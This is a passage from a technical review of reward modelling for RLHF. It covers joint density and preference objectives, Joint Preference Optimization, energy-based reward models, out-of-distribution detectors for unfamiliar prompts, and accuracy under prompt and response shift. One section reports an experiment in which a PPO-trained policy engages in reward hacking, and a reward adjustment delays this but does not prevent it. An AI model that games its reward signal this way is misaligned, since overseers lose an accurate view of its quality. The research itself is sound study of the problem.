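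*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes another way to tie the offset to quality. It models a response's perceived quality as a normal distribution and adds "anchor" labels, which record whether the response clears a fixed standard. Labels for two standards are enough to determine the distribution's mean and standard deviation, neither of which can be determined from comparisons alone. For example, if a response clears a standard of 0 in 84% of judgements and a standard of 1 in 50%, its mean quality is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.

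A developer who wants to estimate both response quality and prompt frequency could give the network two outputs, one for the reward and one for log p(x). Quality and frequency would then no longer compete for the offset, but the joint model would be much like a preference-only reward model with a separate detector. The main remaining difference is that the two outputs share a network, so learning to recognize common prompts might improve the features the reward uses.

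### Why the density is hard to train

JEM could compare the probabilities of two images by summing over only ten or 100 classes, but a joint reward model has to sum over all possible responses to compare the probabilities of two prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. The preference loss avoids this sum because it uses only the two responses being compared, but log p(x) includes it, and Z adds a second sum, over prompts.

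JEM's search for overrated images does not transfer directly to text either, because it changes pixels by small amounts and words cannot be changed that way. Dai and Du describe several ways to train an energy-based model without computing Z. Score matching fits the slope of the log density, which does not depend on Z, but it works only on continuous data. For text, a developer could compare real examples with copies in which one token has changed, or use noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the model to tell real text from artificial text whose probability is known.

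Each of these methods corrects the model only where its comparison examples fall. Dai and Du show that methods that take only short steps from real data barely correct errors far from it. A joint reward model trained this way could keep giving much too high scores to strange prompts with unusual responses, the inputs for which a developer would most want the density to be right. Noise-contrastive estimation can correct errors farther from the data, but only if the artificial text covers the places where the model's scores are high.

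Language models avoid the sum because they predict one token at a time, and their probabilities for each next token add up to 1. If the tokens of a three-token prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it, the prompt has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. A developer can therefore train a language model on users' prompts and use it to compute log p(x) without changing the reward model. This considerably weakens the case for a joint objective. To justify the extra difficulty, joint training would have to improve the rewards or give a better density than the language model does.

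### Common responses and good responses

The objective above models how common prompts are, but not how common responses are. A full joint model would use −λ log p(x, y) instead, which adds a term for p(y | x). The analogy with image classification doesn't hold for this term, because a classifier should predict the label that usually accompanies an image, but the response that usually follows a prompt need not be the one people prefer.

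Suppose a curt answer follows a prompt 80% of the time and a careful answer 20% of the time, but people prefer the careful answer in 73% of comparisons. The careful answer's reward relative to the curt one must be log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 to match the frequencies, but about +1 to match the preferences. Changing the offset does not help, because it cancels in both calculations. A reward trained on both terms would fall somewhere between −1.39 and +1 and match neither the frequencies nor the preferences.

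Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, connect rewards with probability in a different way. They suppose that a judge has an "implicit preference distribution" p* over responses and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability p*(y₁) / (p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with p* in place of exp r. They prove that if judges behave this way and every pair could appear in the data, the best reward model has exp r proportional to p*. In a simulation where each response was a single number, a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered a distribution with two peaks.

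A preference-only reward model already estimates a distribution, but that distribution describes a judge's choices, not how often responses occur. The proof also keeps the prompt fixed, so it doesn't establish how probable one prompt is relative to another.

The same paper shows how much the text a judge prefers can differ from the text a language model is likely to write. The researchers trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as the p* of a simulated judge. The judge preferred a sentence of at most 20 tokens to one of at least 30 in about 97% of comparisons, even though the language model would almost never write such a short sentence. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so extra tokens make it smaller. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a 20-token text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a 30-token text 10⁻³⁰.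 When the researchers corrected for length, the judge preferred the short sentence only about 5% of the time.

Other methods treat how common a response is and how preferred it is as separate factors. One is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues use to train a policy directly from comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues show that if judges choose according to p*, the best policy under DPO is proportional to the starting model's probability times p* to the power 1/β. In the example above, with β = 1, the curt answer gets 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216 and the careful one 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146. After rescaling, the policy gives the careful answer with probability 0.40, up from 0.20. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar product without training, by sampling from an unchanged language model in a way that favours responses with high rewards.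 The frequencies come from the language model and the judgements from the reward model, so neither model has to represent both.

### Joint Preference Optimization

As of December 2026, no published reward model appears to have been trained to model both preferences and a full density over prompts.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked people and ChatGPT to compare answers to different prompts. In one comparison, the first user had asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and the response suggested dry skin as the cause and recommended a bath. The second user had asked for chili recipes, and the assistant replied that it had no experience of cooking. Each response had lost to another answer to its own prompt, but the annotator judged that the first answered its question better.

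Comparisons between responses to different prompts contain information that ordinary preference pairs lack. When both responses had won or both had lost under their own prompts, annotators still chose a winner 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, the earlier winner lost or tied in 48% of comparisons. This may be because some of the earlier winners had beaten only poor responses.

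People agreed somewhat less when comparing responses to different prompts. For summaries of Reddit posts, two human annotators agreed 62% of the time when the posts differed and 69% when they were the same. For answers to general requests, the figures were 68.8% and 70.1%. The researchers warn that some pairs are hard to judge at all, such as an answer about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

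To learn from these data, they proposed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO). If people prefer response y⁺ to prompt x⁺ over response y⁻ to prompt x⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β log [p(x⁺, y⁺) / p_ref(x⁺, y⁺)] − β log [p(x⁻, y⁻) / p_ref(x⁻, y⁻)]),

where p is the policy's probability and p_ref the starting model's. Each joint probability is p(x) × p(y given x), so the difference inside σ contains an extra term for the prompts:

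β log [p(x⁺) / p_ref(x⁺)] − β log [p(x⁻) / p_ref(x⁻)].

If the two prompts are the same, this term is zero and JPO reduces to DPO.

JPO therefore includes the probability of the prompt. Training raises that probability when the prompt's answer won and lowers it when the answer lost, rather than matching it to how often users send the prompt. Suppose β is 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, and training doubles the probability of x⁺ and halves that of x⁻. The difference inside σ then rises by 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.139, even if the probability of each answer given its prompt stays the same. Some of the training signal can thus go into changing the probabilities of prompts, which the policy doesn't write when it answers users.

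Bansal and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B and had ChatGPT compare its responses with the reference responses in the test data. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won. The KTO method learns from individual responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

| Training method | Summaries | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example responses only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
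| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on general requests. It had about twice as many training pairs, because it used pairs between prompts as well as the ordinary ones. Most of the gain on summaries remained when JPO was trained on the same number of pairs as DPO, half of each kind. It then won 71.9% of comparisons, 4.2 points more than DPO.

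It is less clear that the prompt's probability helped. The researchers varied the amount and mix of data but kept the prompt term throughout, so the gain could come entirely from the new comparisons. KTO's result on summaries supports this explanation, since KTO came within 1.5 points of JPO without directly comparing two prompts. ChatGPT both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the scores partly measure how well each policy learned ChatGPT's preferences.

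JPO also trains a policy. The experiments measured the quality of the policy's responses, not how accurately it could score responses written by others, which a developer would need to know about a reward model. JPO's comparisons could still be useful for training a reward model. Sun and colleagues noted that comparisons between prompts put rewards on a common scale. That scale would measure the quality of answers rather than the frequency of prompts.

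### The Energy-Based Reward Model

The Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) of Lochab and Zhang does model a probability density, but over rewards and not over prompts. It starts from a finished reward model, which stays unchanged, and takes the embedding e, the list of numbers that the network computes from a prompt and response just before its final layer. A small added network f then defines

p(r given e) = exp f(e, r) / Z(e),

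where Z(e) is an integral over a single number, the reward. This is much easier to handle than a sum over all texts.

Training needs a target reward for every response, which preference pairs do not provide, so Lochab and Zhang used the base model's scores. They dropped the roughly 25% of pairs on which the base model disagreed with the human label and kept its scores on the rest. They added random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to each score, because the score might be somewhat wrong. They then drew 768 false rewards from a wider distribution around the original score and trained the small network to tell the noisy score from the false ones. The human labels affect this stage only by determining which pairs to drop.

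To score a new response, the finished system starts from the base model's reward if that lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random value in that range. It then adjusts the reward in up to 50 steps toward a value that the small network rates as more plausible. In one example, the base model gave 7.10 to a polite refusal to argue that one gender is superior and 10.59 to a speech that made the argument. After adjustment, the scores were 6.46 and 0.49, so the refusal ranked higher.

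The table shows average results on two benchmarks before and after adjustment, for base models of four sizes. RMB covers harmlessness and helpfulness, and its average combines accuracy on pairs with accuracy at picking the best of several responses.

| Parameters in the base model | RMB before | RMB after | RewardBench before | RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 42.66 | 45.98 | 55.10 | 56.16 |
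| 1.3 billion | 38.77 | 41.12 | 58.18 | 59.13 |
| 2.6 billion | 40.13 | 42.63 | 57.02 | 58.22 |
| 8 billion | 66.69 | 66.86 | 93.14 | 93.43 |

The largest gain was on pairs that test harmlessness, where the smallest model's accuracy rose from 52.14% to 58.11%. On ordinary chat, the same model's accuracy fell from 81.01% to 78.21%. The three smaller base models had accuracies on RMB pairs close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork's earlier reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, was much stronger and hardly improved. The method may therefore mostly correct errors that good reward models do not make.

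Lochab and Zhang also tested whether the adjusted rewards made reward hacking less likely. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps of PPO, using rewards based on their smallest model, and scored it with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. With the adjusted rewards, the policy's score peaked higher and began to fall later than with the base model or with three ways of combining several reward models. The score still fell eventually, so the adjustment delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The differences between the methods were smaller when a KL penalty of 0.1 kept the policy closer to its starting point.

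## The case for a separate check on where the scores apply

A joint model is attractive mainly because it could flag unfamiliar inputs, but a separate detector can do this without changing the reward model, which still predicts preferences. The detector measures how much each input differs from the training data. When the difference passes a threshold, the developer can ignore the reward, ask a person, or send the comparison to a slower, more accurate judge. Training a separate detector cannot make the rewards worse, and it leaves the prompt offset free for other uses, such as recording average quality.

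### Distance from familiar prompts

Anthropic tried an early version of this idea as a filter on requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of conversations, one in which crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and one in which they tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers wanted to recognize the harmful requests using only the ordinary ones, so that the filter would not depend on a list of known harms.

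Their method runs each ordinary prompt through a language model and records its activations, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes. It then calculates the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. A new prompt with activations v gets the score

(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ),

known as the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures each deviation against the usual variation in that direction. Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt with activations 2 and 2 fits the pattern and scores 4.2. A prompt with activations 2 and −2 breaks it and scores 80, although each number is just as far from its mean.

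Bai and colleagues then subtracted a second distance that ignores the correlations. In the example, that distance is 8 for both prompts, so the final scores are −3.8 and 72. The subtraction gives more weight to unusual combinations of activations and less to unusual individual values.

A detector using the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 85%. Giving it just 10 harmful prompts as labelled outliers raised this to 94%. With 10 such examples, a model of only 13 million parameters reached 86%, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger reached without any. However, a detector given these examples depends partly on which harms they contain.

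The same distance works on responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for instance, uses it to count outliers among a policy's responses during training.

### What the energy score measures

Computing distances like these requires a network's activations and examples of its training data, and the owners of reward models often publish neither. LeVine and colleagues therefore built their detector from the two rewards alone. Their energy score, −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂), is high when both rewards are low, so it depends on the prompt offset, which comparisons don't determine.

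LeVine and colleagues tested the score on an open reward model for summaries. They translated English posts, their summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column of the table gives the share of translated inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs; random guessing would also pass 95% of the translated ones.

| Translated text | AUROC | Translated inputs that pass |
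|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Responses only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The detector does better than chance, but it misses most cases of a change that a simple language-identification program would catch. In another test, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words, and detection improved as they changed more of the text.

Reward scores can still detect unfamiliar inputs to some extent, even though preference training doesn't determine the offset for each prompt. A trained network's offsets follow some pattern, and an odd response may lower the reward by itself, but nothing guarantees that pattern. Adding a large enough constant to the reward for every French, Spanish and German prompt would push the AUROC for translated prompts toward 0% without changing the model's preferences or training loss.

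### Artificial outliers and safe prompts

If a few real outliers help so much, a language model could perhaps write more of them. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had Llama 3 70B write a few examples of an unfamiliar kind of task, then use those as patterns for many more. After discarding invalid and repetitive texts, they took a finished reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, and added a single layer that computes

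p(unfamiliar) = σ(w · φ),

where φ is the embedding just before the reward and w is a list of learned weights. They trained only w, so every reward stayed the same.

They treated chat as familiar, and mathematics and code as unfamiliar, because the reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly in the chat part of the benchmark RewardBench but only 58.0% in the reasoning part. The detector, trained with artificial examples, put 94.8% of test inputs in the right category, almost as many as a version trained on real reasoning examples (95.2%).

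Suppose there are 500 chat comparisons and 500 reasoning comparisons, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, with errors independent of the reward model's. The developer then keeps 475 chat comparisons and 25 reasoning ones, and the reward model's accuracy is 96% on these, up from 78% on the full set. But the reward model also ranked 300 of the 500 rejected comparisons correctly. Rejecting them makes sense if a better judge can take over, but it is wasteful if the developer just discards them.

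Chat is also easy to tell from code. Abbas and colleagues tested a harder case outside reward modelling, where the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from the same dataset of conversations and differed mainly in the type of harm. The AUROC was 74%, compared with 86% after training on real outliers and almost 100% when the unfamiliar texts were mathematics problems.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of outliers matters. They trained an image classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier was good at rejecting bottles and cans but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

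*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses no outliers and models only safe prompts. Its method, T3, takes about 40,000 ordinary instructions and turns each into a vector with three different embedding models. It draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. It then computes four statistics for a prompt under each embedding model, such as whether any of these balls contains the prompt and how many do. T3 fits a density to the 12 numbers this gives for safe prompts, and flags a new prompt if its 12 numbers are improbable under that density.

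On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, one version of T3 had an AUROC of 99.4%. With a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts, it wrongly flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts. But the offensive texts were social media posts and the safe ones were instructions to an assistant, so the detector may partly have separated two genres. On two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and XSTest, the same version's AUROC was only 61% and 58%, compared with 85% and 84% for DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples. People can make harmful requests in ordinary words, and distance from ordinary prompts is then of little use for detecting them. Of the nine older detection methods that Ganguly and colleagues adapted to text, seven fell below 50% on both sets, but the other two did better than this version of T3.

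### Why a high density does not mean familiar

A more basic objection to flagging inputs with a low estimated density p(x) is that a model can assign a higher density to data from another distribution than to its own training data, as Glow did with images of house numbers. This objection applies whether the density comes from a joint model or a separate one.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) discovered this failure and measured its size in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, then measured how many bits it needed per colour value to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher density. It needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photos and 2.39 for photos of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average. Two other families of generative model showed the same failure.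 When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it correctly gave them the higher density.

A simple case shows how such a result can arise. Suppose the training data have 100 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Under a model that fits these data perfectly, the log density of a point is a constant minus half the sum of its squared coordinates. That sum averages 100 for training data and 25 for foreign data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so the foreign log density is higher by 37.5 on average. The foreign points lie near the centre, where the density is highest but almost no training points fall. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise trace part of the effect in a simplified version of Glow to the lower variance of the foreign images.

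Li and colleagues argue that a better density model wouldn't solve this problem, because density is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign are proportional to

p(x given foreign) / p(x given familiar),

and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging points with a low true density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives 92.1%, because it ranks points by how far to the right they lie, which is the best possible rule here.

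The same objection applies to Bai and colleagues' filter. Up to constants, the squared Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the log density of a normal distribution, so it also measures only the denominator. When Li and colleagues deliberately made such a density fit an image network's features worse, detection improved.

Features can also fail by omitting information that wasn't needed in training. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to learn what separates cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. A reward model's embedding might similarly omit whatever marks a prompt as new if that information never helped predict preferences.

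### Comparing two densities

For text, the missing numerator can be estimated with a language model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a general language model as a stand-in for the distribution of unfamiliar text, and a copy fine-tuned on the familiar texts for the denominator. The score is p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

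Suppose a short foreign text has a log probability of −35 under the base model and −40 under the tuned one, and a long familiar text has −330 and −300. Under the tuned model's probability alone, the familiar text would look far stranger because it has more words. The log ratio, base minus tuned, is +5 for the foreign text and −30 for the familiar one, so it correctly ranks the foreign text as stranger.

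The ratio separated familiar from foreign text much better than plain probability did. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and sentences from film reviews as the foreign text, plain probability under a Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, while the ratio reached 100%. With longer film reviews as the foreign text, plain probability reached 75.5% and the ratio again reached 100%. These are easy cases because the texts differ in both topic and style, and earlier work with smaller models had found the ratio inferior to other methods.

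A developer could compute the ratio for the prompt, the response, the two together, or the response given the prompt, to check separately for prompt shift and response shift. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short question may contain too little text to judge, so they have the tuned model answer it and then score the question and answer together. For example, a model tuned on mathematics answered a yes-or-no question about nuclear power plants with a needless calculation, and this strange answer makes it easier to detect that the question is unfamiliar.

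Another reply is to test whether the density is typical rather than high. In the example with 100 coordinates, the sum of squares for training data averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Foreign data with a sum of 25 lie more than five standard deviations away, so a check for both unusually high and unusually low densities would flag them. T3 uses this idea, though it measures typicality through neighbours.

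Neither reply settles the matter, because the ratio depends on how well the base model represents the foreign text that arrives, and "typical" can be defined in many ways. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews such remedies for image models and reports that many did worse than plain density where plain density already worked, such as detecting ordinary photos with a model trained on house numbers. It also describes the ultimate cause of the original failure as unresolved. This favours keeping a reward model's detector separate, so that a developer can replace a ratio with a better score without retraining anything that affects the rewards.

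### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful only if the reward model makes more mistakes on them. In LeVine and colleagues' tests, translating only the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by two points, so flagging every translated prompt would have rejected scores that were nearly as accurate as the rest.

Bai and colleagues' data show that the usefulness of a flag depends on the reward model. A model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, so a warning about harmful prompts would have been useful. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to judge both. Distance from the helpfulness data would flag the same prompts for both models, but for the second model the flags would not identify unreliable scores.

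Most of the experiments above, including those on T3, Bai and colleagues' filter, the energy score and the likelihood ratio, measure only whether a detector can separate two sets of texts. A test in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also measured only this, and found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Abbas and colleagues chose a category with a high error rate but did not check whether the detector's score predicted errors within it.

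Researchers ran such a check on a toxicity classifier. They removed the 20% of inputs that a detector rated most suspect and measured the classifier's errors on the rest. Their own detector removed 60% of the foreign texts and clearly lowered the error rate, while the energy score barely lowered it.

For reward models, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) reports a direct test on 2,000 held-out prompts, in which low-uncertainty predictions were more accurate than high-uncertainty ones. The most thorough test is in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025). They begin with a problem in a common way of estimating uncertainty, which is to train several reward models and measure how far their scores differ. Two models whose rewards differ only by a prompt offset would seem to disagree, although they predict exactly the same preferences. Comparing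 each model's reward differences between responses to the same prompt would remove this false disagreement.

Xu and colleagues instead trained a single network that reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts the reward difference, so there is no offset left to choose. An ordinary network can be very confident far from its training data, because its confidence depends on the distance to the boundary between its two answers, as *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) explains. Xu and colleagues used that paper's remedy, which replaces the last layer with one that also estimates how far an input lies from the training pairs. From the features φ of a pair it computes

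u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ),

where λ is a constant and Σ is large in directions that the training pairs rarely covered. The network divides its predicted difference by u. A difference of 2 means a preference probability of 88% when u is 1, but only 81% when u is 1.4.

They trained on 6,766 pairs and tested on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The average u was higher on both than on the original data, and accuracy fell as u rose. They then sent the pairs with the highest u to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before it judges. As a control, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs, because a stronger judge would raise accuracy whichever pairs it received.

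| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, highest u sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Choosing pairs by u worked better than choosing at random, so the flags identified comparisons where a second opinion was more valuable. On RewardBench's safety questions, however, sending 42.5% of all pairs by u gave an accuracy of 90.0%, while sending the same share at random gave 91.6%. The experiment also does not separate unfamiliar prompts from unfamiliar responses, since u describes the whole input. It therefore supports a separate check on the scores but provides little evidence about whether that check should model prompt frequency.

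Distance and uncertainty can even change in opposite directions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment with policies trained by DPO at different values of β, the strength of the pull toward the starting model. As β rose, the policies' responses moved closer to the average of the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about them. Detectors based on distance and on disagreement would therefore have given conflicting results about whether these responses were becoming safer to score.

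To find out which warning to trust, a developer needs enough judged comparisons from the new setting to measure errors on both flagged and unflagged inputs. Adding those comparisons to the reward model's training data might also remove some of the errors the detector was meant to catch.

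## How accuracy changes when prompts or responses change

Researchers have two ways to test whether unfamiliar prompts make a reward model's rankings less accurate. Some keep the responses and alter the prompt, for example by translating it. Others take both prompts and responses from a new source. For example, they test a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts on summaries of news articles. The second test is closer to what happens when an assistant gets new users, but because the responses change along with the prompts, a loss of accuracy could come from either or both.

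### Tests on recent reward models

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied prompts and responses separately. They trained reward models on responses from one set of language models, using a fixed reward model instead of human judges, and then tested the trained reward models in four situations.

| | Responses from the same language models | Responses from other language models |
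|---|---|---|
| Prompts used in training | No shift | Response shift |
| New prompts | Prompt shift | Both |

Hong and colleagues trace much of the lost accuracy to the size of the embeddings, the internal numbers that the network's last layer multiplies by a list of weights to compute the reward. Doubling the embeddings doubles the gap between two rewards. For a correctly ranked pair, increasing the gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Training can therefore reduce the loss by inflating embeddings, without giving the model a better basis for preferring one response. Hong and colleagues found that embeddings came to differ too much in size, and they added a penalty that pulls the sum of all rewards in a training batch toward zero.

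The penalty improved robustness in all four situations. It discourages very large prompt offsets, because a prompt with huge rewards would push its batch's sum away from zero. But it contains no information about how common any prompt is. At least some errors on new prompts therefore seem to come from how preference training scales the scores, and a developer can reduce them without modelling p(x).

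In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs from RewardBench. They applied 28 transformations meant to change the form of the text but keep the correct ranking the same. Some transformations alter only the prompt, such as replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Others alter only the responses, and many alter both.

In the benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the problems or the reasoning, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so the reward models must have been relying partly on the format.

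They also trained a reward model of their own. Paraphrasing both the prompt and the responses lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points on chat and 11.8 on safety. To reduce these drops, they trained a second version to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. This cut the average drop in chat accuracy across all the transformations from 15.3 points to 7.9, but it also lowered accuracy on the original chat pairs from 93.6% to 90.5%. In preliminary experiments, paraphrasing the prompts instead of the responses worked less well, which is weak evidence that varying the responses was more useful for training than varying the wording of the prompts.

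A reward model's accuracy can fall much further when the subject changes than when only the wording does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), one kind of explicit reward model trained on mathematics was 97.9% accurate on familiar data, 91.8% accurate when only the wording or language of the responses changed, and 56.3% accurate in other domains, which is close to guessing. Both the prompts and the responses are new in other domains, so the last figure does not show which of them caused the drop.

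### Translated and scrambled text

In the 2023 translation experiment described above for their detector, LeVine and colleagues changed prompts and responses separately. They measured both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if a reward model is 80% confident on average in one group and ranks 70% of those pairs correctly, the gap for that group is 10 points.

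| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

In 1,000 comparisons, translating the prompts caused about 20 extra mistakes, and translating the responses caused about 66. Translating both caused 79, slightly fewer than the sum. The pattern was the same for French, German and Spanish. The reward model's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better with translated prompts than with English ones, but the model was more overconfident with translated responses.

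The reward model may not be the only cause of the accuracy gap between translated prompts and translated responses. If people preferred a summary for its smoother English, machine translation could remove that difference and make the original label wrong. Translating only the post avoids this problem because the summaries stay the same. The mismatch between a French summary and an English post probably doesn't explain the gap, since accuracy was even lower when the post was translated too.

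LeVine and colleagues also measured accuracy on English text after randomly changing some of the words, which put "juryman" and "trombidiid" into a sentence about a relationship. Accuracy fell as they changed more words, and changes to the responses again lowered it more than changes to the prompts. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than they expected.

As responses were damaged more, the reward model's calibration first got worse and then improved. Light damage reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Under heavy damage its confidence fell too, and its calibration became better than on normal text. Good calibration doesn't make the model accurate, since a model that guesses at random with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. These results mean that confidence is least trustworthy for responses that are only slightly strange,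 which are also the hardest for a detector to flag.

These experiments used one small reward model and one task. Summarization favours a reward model that makes little use of the prompt, because the request is always the same and a garbled summary looks bad whatever the post was about. LeVine and colleagues say that their random edits do not represent any real shift, and that the human labels may no longer apply to heavily damaged text. Their results are good evidence that changes in responses can matter more than changes in prompts, but the two-point loss is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy would fall for a modern assistant whose users start asking about new subjects.

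### New sources of prompts and responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) studies more natural shifts. It compares explicit reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, both trained on the same preference data.

In the prompt-shift test, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of people. In the response-shift test, they were trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses judged by GPT-4. They were then tested on UltraFeedback's test prompts with new responses, also judged by GPT-4, from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had gone through further preference training. The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one under both kinds of shift. These controlled tests used only one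 small language model, Gemma-2B.

In a larger set of experiments, Lin and colleagues let everything change at once. They trained three language models on each of three datasets, then tested them on the same dataset and on five others. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, explicit models ranked 76.6% of pairs correctly on familiar data and 66.3% on the other datasets, while implicit models went from 76.7% to 63.5%. Lin and colleagues describe a mean drop in accuracy of 3% for implicit models, with a maximum of 7%. That mean matches the gap between implicit and explicit models on unfamiliar data, which is much smaller than the implicit models' total loss of about 13 points.

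Part of that ten-point loss may occur because some test sets are harder than others. The table gives a fairer comparison for explicit models based on Gemma-2B by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Arena contains votes from people who compared two chatbots.

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
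|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

On Arena's comparisons, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena itself. UltraFeedback supplied about 15 times as many training examples, which may have made up for the unfamiliar source. On HH-RLHF, the same model scored 12.4 points lower than the one trained on that dataset. More than the prompts changed in this test, because HH-RLHF's conversations include attempts to provoke harmful answers, and people judged them by a different standard from the one GPT-4 applied to UltraFeedback. A detector that flagged every prompt from a new source would have correctly warned of lower accuracy on HH-RLHF but would have given a false warning on Arena.

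The gap between the two kinds of reward model also affected the policies trained with them. Lin and colleagues used each kind to choose training responses for Gemma-2B on a new set of prompts. After two rounds, the policy trained with the explicit model won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, and the one trained with the implicit model won 11.1%. Before any preference training, Gemma-2B had won 5.9%.

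### Large changes of subject and small traps

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) has the most varied collection of shifts, with 69 pairs of training and test datasets. In the "extreme" shifts, the two datasets differ greatly in subject, difficulty, language or format. In the "probing" shifts, the test examples test whether the reward model has learned a particular wrong rule.

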